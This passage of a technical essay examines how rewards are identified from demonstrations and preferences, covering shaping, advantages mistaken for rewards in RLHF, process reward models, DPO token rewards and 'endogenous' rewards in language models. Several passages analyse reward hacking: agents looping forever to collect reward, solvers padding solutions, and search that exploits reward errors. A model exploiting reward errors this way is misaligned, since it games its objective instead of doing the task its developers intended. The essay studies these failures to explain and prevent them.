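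Cao and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Amin, Jiang and Singh, which recovers state-only rewards up to a constant and a scale by observing demonstrators in several suitably chosen environments. The scale is undetermined because that work doesn't use the entropy bonus, so nothing fixes the size of a reward relative to the demonstrator's noise.

A second environment can satisfy the condition and still be nearly useless. If the "open" door opens only one time in a hundred, Φ(N) − Φ(D) has a hundredth of its former weight in the equations, and any error in the estimated choice probabilities counts a hundred times as much. Cao and colleagues recommend checking for this problem using the singular values of the system of equations.

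### Impatience and deadlines

The second demonstrator can also act in the same maze with a different discount factor. Suppose one has γ = 0.9 and the other has γ′ = 0.5, with potentials Φ and Φ′. The reward for each mistake must agree, so 0.1Φ(s) = 0.5Φ′(s) and Φ′ is a fifth of Φ in N, K and D. For fetching the key, this gives

0.9Φ(K) − Φ(N) = 0.5 × 0.2Φ(K) − 0.2Φ(N), so 0.8Φ(K) = 0.8Φ(N)

The same calculation gives Φ(D) = Φ(K), and the actions in D and T give Φ(T) = 2Φ(D), so only one number remains free. We therefore learn more here from an impatient demonstrator than from both altered mazes together, because changing the discount factor changes the weight of every next state at once. A means to a goal loses value as the demonstrator becomes more impatient, and loses more the further it is from the goal, whereas a reward for fetching the key would keep its full weight at the moment of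 fetching.

The last free parameter again concerns the treasure. A penalty of 0.05 for each step before the final door, a reward of 0.4 for entering and no reward for collecting the treasure fit both demonstrators' behavior exactly.

Such a pair is hard to find outside a simulation. The two demonstrators must have the same reward, and the observer must know their discount factors. Van der Laan and colleagues note that choices don't reveal a discount factor without further assumptions. The two discount factors must also be far apart. With 0.9 and 0.89, the 0.8 in the equation above falls to about 0.09, so errors in the data matter roughly nine times as much.

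Giving the demonstrator a deadline may be easier to arrange. Cao and colleagues, extending a 2021 result by Kim and colleagues, consider a demonstrator who has a fixed number of steps and whose reward doesn't change over time. The observer must also know the reward the demonstrator gets for its final state. With deterministic dynamics, the observer can then determine the reward up to a constant if the starting state can lead back to itself and the number of steps exceeds the distance to the furthest state. In the key maze, the end state is four steps from N, so five steps are enough.

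N illustrates the reason. Collecting the treasure takes four actions. The demonstrator fetches the key nearly every time when four or more steps are left, but only half the time when there are too few steps left to reach the treasure. Someone who liked having or picking up the key would still go for it on the last step. The earlier results treat the policy as fixed, so they leave out this comparison between steps when the key is useful and steps when it isn't.

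### Preferring simple rewards

If no second environment or deadline is available, the observer can instead prefer some kinds of reward over others. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) search among all the rewards that fit, using a score that expresses this preference. They study demonstrators with a fixed horizon whose rewards may change from step to step, which adds a free value for every state at every step.

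Their first preference is for rewards that change as seldom as possible. The algorithm starts at the end of the horizon and extends an interval backwards for as long as one constant reward can explain the choices, then starts a new interval. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes. The preference is well founded for a demonstrator with a deadline and a constant reward, because by Cao and colleagues' theorem only one constant reward fits, apart from an added constant. In the maze it would pick the treasure. If the demonstrator has no deadline and its policy never changes, the preference doesn't narrow the set, since every choice of v(s) gives a constant reward.

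The method needs a great deal of data and tends to find too few changes when it has less. In a 5 × 5 grid with 50 steps and five changes of reward, it found all five from 8 million trajectories, 3.5 on average from 1 million and 1.1 from 200,000.

The second preference is for rewards that are weighted sums of a few fixed maps, with weights that vary over time. The number of maps is the rank of a matrix with one column of rewards per time step. Minimising rank is difficult, so Shehab and colleagues minimise the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. They tested this on a simulated agent whose interest in "home" and "water" drifted, much like the goal maps that Ashwood and colleagues fitted to mice. They then planned with each recovered reward in two new grids, one with barriers and one with sticky squares, and measured how well the resulting policy predicted the behaviour of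 an agent with the true reward. Higher scores are better:

| Source of the policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Reward with the nuclear-norm preference | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Copy of the policy from the old grid | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Ashwood and colleagues' method | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL with a constant reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

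The preferred reward nearly matched the true one. In the grid with barriers, the other two rewards did worse than copying the old policy, so transferring a recovered reward isn't always better than transferring the policy. The low-rank preference had an advantage here because the true reward consisted of two maps. The nuclear norm also favours small rewards, and favouring small rewards already worked poorly in the key maze.

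### When sparsity finds the goal

Shehab and colleagues apply sparsity to changes over time. An observer might instead prefer a reward that is zero for most states and actions, which is also a natural way to make a learned reward easier to read. Because shaping doesn't change the original behaviour, the observer can choose the potential after training to cancel as many entries as possible. The crude reward from the 1999 discussion gave 0.9 for the key and −0.1 for most later steps. It has five nonzero entries in the key maze, which the right potential reduces to one.

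But two rewards have a single nonzero entry. One gives 1 for collecting the treasure, and the other gives 0.9 for entering the room. Counting nonzero entries therefore can't distinguish the goal from the last step before it.

The number of nonzero rewards is hard to minimise in large problems, so a common shortcut is to minimise the sum of the absolute rewards instead. Ng and Russell's penalty had the same form. In the maze, this sum is 1 for the treasure reward and 0.9 for the entry reward, but the smallest possible sum is about 0.244. The reward with that sum gives zero for every correct action and penalties of about 0.073, 0.081 and 0.09 for the three mistakes, which are again the advantages. The shortcut therefore returns a reward that isn't sparse, because the three small penalties add up to less than one large prize.

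True counting does find the goal if there are several ways to reach it. Suppose the doorway has two actions that lead into the treasure room, walking and crawling. Moving the reward from the treasure to these actions takes two entries, one for each action, while the treasure still needs only one, so the treasure reward is the sparsest.

A preference for rewards with few nonzero entries favours the means when one means serves many ends. Suppose that the doorway leads to three treasure rooms, each worth 1, so the true reward has three nonzero entries. The same behaviour also fits a reward with only two: 0.81 for opening the door and −0.09 for each step of waiting in the doorway, with nothing for any treasure. An observer who prefers fewer entries therefore concludes that the demonstrator likes opening doors. This mistake is most likely with keys, money and other things that people want for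 many different purposes.

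## 2022 to 2026: advantages and Q-values as rewards in preference learning and language models

The methods described so far infer rewards from demonstrations, but an observer can also learn them from people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two short stretches of behaviour. The learner fits a reward function to many such choices, then trains an agent on it. OpenAI used a version of this method for ChatGPT. RLHF also has the problem of separating means from ends, because a person may prefer a stretch of behaviour for what happens in it or for what it leads to.

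### Two models of how people choose

The literature calls each stretch of behaviour a segment. To learn from people's choices, the learner needs a model of how they compare segments, and most work has assumed that they add up the rewards collected in each. That sum is the segment's partial return. If R₁ and R₂ are the partial returns of two segments of equal length, the standard model is

P(first preferred) = logistic(R₁ − R₂), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

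Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best course of action. The regret of a step is the value lost by taking it, which is the best policy's advantage with the sign reversed:

regret = Σ [V(s) − Q(s,a)] = −Σ A(s,a), summing over the steps in the segment

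P(first preferred) = logistic(regret₂ − regret₁)

In the key maze with a treasure worth 50, the two models make very different predictions about one-step segments:

| Choice | If people judge by partial return | If people judge by regret |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching the key over trying the locked door | 50% | 97.5% |
| Opening the door over waiting with the key | 50% | 98.3% |
| Collecting the treasure over fetching the key | almost 100% | 50% |

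Partial return makes an implausible prediction in the first two rows, since most people would think it better to fetch the key than to push at a locked door. Regret seems less natural in the third row, where it predicts that people are indifferent between taking a correct first step and getting the prize.

Knox and colleagues give the example of two cars near a brick wall, one speeding towards it and the other escaping a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape has been penalised so far, so partial return favours the car that is about to crash. Partial return can also favour a bad decision with a lucky outcome, such as buying a lottery ticket that wins.

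Knox and colleagues then collected choices from people who compared segments in a grid world. Regret predicted these choices better than partial return, and the rewards learned with the regret model tended to produce better policies. These results are direct evidence for the regret model, but they come from one deterministic task. The model assumes that people can recognise good play. Knox and colleagues say this is less likely when people lack expertise, and suspect that people can judge by either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

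### What the choices reveal about the reward

Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of choices based on regret identifies a reward with the same best policies as the true one. They also prove that choices based on partial return can fail to identify such a reward in three cases. If people never make mistakes, their choices don't show how much better one segment is than another. If episodes can differ in length, comparing segments of equal length can't reveal a constant added to every step's reward, and that constant can affect whether the agent should end the episode. If each segment is a single step, the choices contain no evidence about the discount factor, although the best policy may depend on it.

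However, choices based on regret reveal less about a person's motive than choices based on partial return. Shaping doesn't change advantages, so it doesn't change any choice based on regret. A person who wants the treasure and one whose shaped reward includes a bonus for getting the key would answer every question the same way. Choices based on partial return can distinguish these two people, as Skalse and colleagues showed for comparisons that include segments of different lengths. The better Knox and colleagues' regret model describes people, the less we can learn from their preferences about whether they want something as an end or as a means.

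### The advantage mistaken for a reward

Most RLHF systems assume partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, asked what such a system learns if people actually judge by regret. Both preference models sum a function g over the steps of each segment and apply the same logistic function to the difference between the two sums. The function g is the reward under partial return and the optimal policy's advantage under regret. The learning algorithm finds the g that best fits people's choices, so if they judge by regret, it finds the advantage, which the engineer then mistakes for the reward.

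An agent that plans with the exact advantages, A*, as its reward behaves optimally in the original maze, as the earlier example showed. Knox and colleagues prove that this holds in general, for any discount factor.

The exact advantage also speeds up learning because it is the true reward shaped by V, and an estimate with some error still helps. Knox and colleagues ran Q-learning in 100 environments and found that it needed less experience when the reward was an advantage estimated from 100,000 simulated preferences than when it was the true reward. They point out that this training is unnecessary, since an agent can take the action with the highest estimated advantage in each state.

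### Errors that add up around a loop

Planning with an estimated advantage can fail even if the environment stays the same. Adding the same constant to the estimated advantage at every step doesn't change comparisons between segments of equal length, so preference data can't rule it out. Knox and colleagues note that this leaves the highest advantage in each state, which should be exactly 0, undetermined.

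In the key maze with a treasure worth 1, any plan from N that never finishes is then worth 10c − 0.729, while going for the treasure takes four steps and is worth 3.439c. The agent therefore does better by never finishing once c is above about 0.111. For example, pushing at the locked door forever earns a small positive reward for each failed attempt, and these rewards eventually add up to more than the larger rewards for the four correct steps.

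A negative constant has the opposite effect. Suppose the maze where people gave their preferences also had an exit in N. Leaving by it is worth c − 0.729. This is more than going for the treasure is worth when c is below about −0.299, so the agent leaves at once to avoid further penalties. An agent that takes the highest entry in each state still goes for the treasure in all these cases, because adding a constant doesn't change which entry is highest.

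Real errors also vary from state to state, so Knox and colleagues look at loops, which are segments that start and end in the same state. Without discounting, if any loop has a positive total reward, the agent can collect unlimited reward by repeating it and never finishes. If every loop has a negative total, the agent finishes because staying would keep lowering its total reward without limit. Discounting weakens both effects, which is why c has to be well above zero to trap the agent in the key maze. A positive loop hurts in tasks where the best policy finishes and helps in tasks where it doesn't, and having only negative loops has the opposite effect.

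### The tests and a partial repair

To test this, Knox and colleagues compared an agent that planned with the estimated advantage as its reward and one that took the action with the highest estimated advantage. They used 90 small gridworlds with simulated preferences, and varied the number of preferences (10, 100 or 1,000), the length of the segments (one or two steps) and whether the preferences were noisy. The two agents performed differently in only 75 of the 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop predicted which did better. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

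The result supports the explanation, although the test apparently used the same 90 small gridworlds that the hypothesis came from. The failure was uncommon in these tasks, since the two agents performed equally in 93 per cent of runs. But 10 preferences may be too few for either agent to do well, so they may have performed equally badly in some of those runs.

One fix is to let segments continue after the episode ends, with a reward of 0 for each step in the end state. In the maze, a person who judges by regret finds "collect the treasure, then stay in the end state" as good as "enter, then collect the treasure". If each step before the end had a constant error c, these segments would total c and 2c, which are equal only if c is 0. The comparison therefore rules out a nonzero constant error. In 30 gridworlds, including such steps moved the highest entry in each state closer to 0, but not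 all the way. Knox and colleagues warn that an arbitrary bias for or against finishing often remains.

A more direct repair subtracts the highest entry in each state from all the entries in that state. In the 90 gridworlds, this removed every difference between the two agents. But Knox and colleagues advise against it, because it can change the best policy if people actually judge by partial return. In the key maze, the learner would in that case have found the true reward, and the subtraction would change the treasure's reward from 1 to 0. Every reward would then be 0, so the agent would have no reason to fetch the key or do anything else.

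### Replies in a conversation

Knox and colleagues think that the same mistake, treating an advantage as a reward, may explain the odd practice of training chatbots as if the rest of the conversation did not matter. Developers learn a score for single replies and then train the model to choose the reply with the highest score, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. If people judge by regret, the same code is correct for any discount factor, because the score is an advantage that already accounts for the rest of the conversation.

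A person may prefer a chatbot reply that asks a clarifying question because it makes a good answer more likely later. An engineer who treats a score learned from such preferences as a reward would conclude that people like the questions themselves. This mistake does little harm while the chatbot chooses one reply at a time. It matters more if someone adds up the scores over whole conversations, because scores that are generally too high or too low could teach the chatbot to prolong a conversation or cut it short. It is still unknown whether people judge chatbot replies by regret, since the evidence from human choices comes from a grid world.

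### Scoring each step of an answer

Language models that solve mathematical problems write out many steps before their final answer. Developers can reward only the final answer, which is called outcome supervision, or every step, which is called process supervision. Paying people to mark each step is expensive. A cheaper method is to have a model complete the solution many times from a given step. The fraction of completions that reach the right answer estimates the step's Q-value for that model.

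Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied which of these quantities can safely serve as a reward. They consider tasks with a fixed number of steps, H, and no discounting. Take any policy μ, good or bad, and use its advantage as the reward. An agent that follows another policy π then collects on average

(true return of π) − (true return of μ)

The second term doesn't depend on π, so the new reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. This is another case of shaping, with μ's value-to-go as the potential. A developer can therefore use the advantage of any available model and doesn't need the best policy's.

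The guarantee still holds approximately when the estimate contains errors. If every entry is wrong by at most e, each policy's total over H steps is wrong by at most He, so planning with the estimate gives a policy whose true total is at most 2He below the best. Jia and colleagues prove a more general bound for errors that are small on average. These bounds are consistent with the loop failures, which arise because an episode can go on indefinitely. When the number of steps is fixed, a constant error adds the same amount to every policy's total.

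Q-values have no such guarantee. Jia and colleagues prove with a two-step example that using a policy's Q-values as the reward can lose at least a third of the attainable return. A solver first chooses method B or method C and gets no reward for the choice. Method B then gives a reward of 1 for a good finish and 0 for a bad one, while method C gives 2/3 and 1/2. The policy μ chooses B and always finishes badly with either method, so its Q-values are 0 for choosing B and 1/2 for choosing C.

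| Plan | True return | Total with μ's Q-values as reward | Total with μ's advantages as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method B, good finish | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Method C, good finish | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

With the Q-values as rewards, the new agent chooses C and gets 2/3 instead of 1. It receives credit twice for the value of method C, once when it chooses the method and again when it finishes, just as the agent that stood in the doorway did. The advantages reproduce the true returns, because μ's own return is 0. But the agent has to plan ahead with them. If it took the action with the highest advantage, as Knox and colleagues recommend for the best policy's advantage, it would choose C.

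The loss in this example arises because μ finishes some solutions badly. In a deterministic task, planning with μ's Q-values would be safe if μ were the best policy, all solutions had the same number of steps, and only the final answer earned a reward. No plan could then have a higher Q-value than the best plan at any step. Language models rarely meet these conditions, because the model that completes the solutions makes mistakes and solutions vary in length.

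### Models trained to predict Q-values

Some step-scoring models are nevertheless trained on Q-values and work well, because developers use them differently. Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, define a step's Q-value by the chance of reaching the right final answer after it. They argue that the value should rise slightly with each correct step, fall sharply at the first wrong one, and then keep falling. Their model, PQM, learns to rank steps in this order.

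Li and Li tested PQM by having it choose among up to 128 sampled solutions to each problem. On MATH500, a set of difficult mathematics problems, it chose a correct solution 51.4 per cent of the time when the solutions came from the language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct. An older scorer, which classified each step separately as right or wrong, achieved 39.8 per cent. Part of this gap arose because the older scorer did worse when it had more solutions to choose from. With only eight solutions, PQM achieved 47.6 per cent and the older scorer 43.6 per cent.

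These results don't conflict with Jia and colleagues' theorem. PQM judges a solution by its lowest-scoring step and never adds the scores up, so it can't count the same future success twice. Reinforcement learning normally does add rewards up, and the outcome then depends on the scale of the scores. Here are two steps from Li and Li's worked example, in which the solver simplifies an equation correctly and then makes its first mistake:

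| Score | Correct step | First wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer | 0.482 | 0.004 |
| The same chance as log-odds, which is PQM's raw output | −0.070 | −5.445 |
| Change in the chance since the previous step | −0.005 | −0.478 |

If the reward is the chance of success, every additional correct step adds about 0.48, so a solver can earn more by padding its solution with harmless lines. If the reward is the log-odds, each of these steps gets a small penalty, so the solver has a reason to stop early. The two scales contain the same information but create opposite biases, much like the positive and negative constants in the key maze. Rewarding the change in the chance of success avoids both biases, because a harmless line that doesn't change the chance gets 0. If only the final answer earns a true reward, this change is the advantage, so Jia and colleagues' guarantee applies.

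The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes two other designs. Q-RM trains a separate model to output a Q-value for each token (a word or piece of a word). A developer would still have to convert these values into rewards or advantages to plan with them. CRM estimates the probability h that the solution goes wrong at each step, given that it was right until then, and gives the step a reward of log(1 − h). The rewards add up to the log probability that the solution has stayed correct. No step's reward is above 0, so padding the solution with extra lines can't raise the total, and it lowers the total slightly whenever CRM estimates some risk of error in those lines.

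### A language model's own probabilities

To choose the next token, a language model computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, then samples one with probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. A softmax demonstrator chooses actions by the same rule if we treat the text so far as the state, the next token as the action and the logits as Q-values.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, conclude that every language model is the optimal softmax policy for some reward. They apply this to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices between answers without first fitting a separate reward model. DPO starts from a reference model π_ref and penalises the new model π for moving away from it. With β for the strength of the penalty, the trained model satisfies

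β log π(a|s) − β log π_ref(a|s) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)

The left side is easy to compute for any token, and developers often use it as the token's reward. The right side is the true reward shaped by V, so this token reward is again an advantage. Over a whole answer, the token rewards add up to the true total reward minus the value of the prompt.

When people compare two answers to the same prompt, the value of the prompt cancels, so the advantage and the true reward fit their choices equally well. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent any reward for individual tokens, up to potential-based shaping without discounting. The partial return and regret models also agree here because, as Knox and colleagues noted in 2022, they coincide when both segments start in the same state and run to the end of a deterministic task.

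Rafailov and colleagues tested these token rewards on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters that summarised Reddit posts. In one example, they took a correct summary about a salary negotiation and changed an offer of 38k to 250k and an entry-level job to a management position. The token rewards picked out both errors, although training used only judgements of whole summaries. The result is encouraging, but they present it as qualitative.

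Rafailov and colleagues also searched for answers with a higher total probability under the trained model, which is equivalent to searching for a higher reward. Keeping five candidate texts at a time instead of one raised the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the human-chosen ones by 10 to 15 per cent. Keeping more candidates made the summaries much longer and worse, which they interpret as a sign that the search was exploiting errors in the reward. The posts were not used in training but came from the same data set, so this tests new examples of the same task, not a new environment.

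### Rewards from ordinary next-token training

DPO needs data on people's preferences, but Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a general reward function, which they call the endogenous reward. They treat the training text as demonstrations and apply IQ-Learn's formula with the logits as Q-values, so a token's reward is its logit minus the discounted soft value of the next state.

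*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* lists the assumptions behind this result. The text must consist of near-optimal demonstrations, and each token must lead to a known next state. The survey also describes a 2025 proof that fine-tuning a language model on example answers is equivalent to inverse Q-learning.

Writing text satisfies the assumption about the next state, because the model appends each token to the existing text. The assumption about demonstrations is much more doubtful, because people write jokes, mistakes and lies for many different reasons. A model trained on all of this text gives a common misconception a higher logit than a rare truth. The formula then attributes the misconception's frequency to a reward that perhaps no writer had.

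Even if the assumptions hold, the logits, like IQ-Learn's Q-values, have one free number per state, which Rafailov and colleagues identify with the potential. Suppose a model answers a question with "Paris" and then either ends the text or adds a comma. The logit for "Paris" is 6, and γ is 1.

| Logits after "Paris" | Chance of ending there | Reward for "Paris" | Reward for ending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
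| 3 for ending, 0 for a comma | 95% | 2.95 | 3 | 5.95 |
| 7 for ending, 4 for a comma | 95% | −1.05 | 7 | 5.95 |

The two models write exactly the same text. In the first row, naming the right city earns about as much as stopping, while the rewards in the second row seem to penalize naming it and favor only stopping. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so the training text gives no evidence about which row is right.

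The total is the same in both rows, which limits what the reward can contribute. Without discounting, the endogenous rewards of a complete answer add up to its log probability plus a number that depends only on the prompt. The reward therefore ranks complete answers to the same prompt by how likely the model was to write them. Reinforcement learning on the model's own reward, with the original bonus for randomising, reproduces the original model. With a smaller bonus, it makes the model's most likely answers even more likely. The reward may still be useful for judging another model's answers, since the two models can assign different probabilities to the same answer.

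*LC-ERD* (2026) presents a method for models that improve their own reasoning, and derives its reward from the logits with the same formula. It claims to remove the ambiguity by choosing the smallest reward that fits the data. Such a rule can select a single reward, but that reward may not be the true one. In the key maze, the smallest shaped reward gave 0.019 for a treasure worth 1. The formula also doesn't automatically select the smallest reward, because its result depends on the arbitrary level of the logits, as the two rows for "Paris" show.

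*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) raises a different doubt, about how well such rewards generalise when a model learns from preferences. Its mathematical analysis compares pairs of tokens from two answers, one used in training and one not. Each pair has a coefficient that depends on the tokens themselves and on the probabilities the model assigned. If the two tokens are the same and the model gave each a probability of 10 per cent, the coefficient is at least 0.8. It is usually much smaller if the tokens differ. Training on one good answer may therefore raise the reward of other answers that share its wording more than that of an equally good paraphrase.

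### When actions lead somewhere new

Much of the ambiguity in a recovered reward is harmless as long as the model only writes a complete answer to a given prompt. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes text generation as a decision process with known, deterministic dynamics. Because these dynamics never change, every shaped version of the reward favours the same answers.

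The choice among shaped versions of a reward matters when someone interprets a single token's reward as a motive or compares totals across prompts. Difficult and easy prompts have different values, which the sum of DPO's token rewards leaves out, so an excellent answer to one prompt can score lower than a mediocre answer to another.

It also matters when a model uses tools or talks to people, because what follows an action then depends on more than the text the model wrote. Suppose a model learned to query a database before answering. The query gets a high token reward because it used to lead to good answers. If the database stops returning useful records and nothing in the text before the query shows this, the query still gets the same reward. Like the (s,a) table in the key maze, the token reward has the old dynamics built into it.

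None of the experiments described here tests this case. Knox and colleagues used the same gridworlds for learning and planning, and Li and Li used PQM to choose between finished solutions. Rafailov and colleagues leave conversations with several turns and agents that browse the web to future work. A suitable experiment would be to learn token rewards from an agent with a working tool, change what the tool does, and train a new agent on the old rewards. If the new agent kept using the tool when it no longer helped, the old rewards would have encoded tool use as an end rather than a means.
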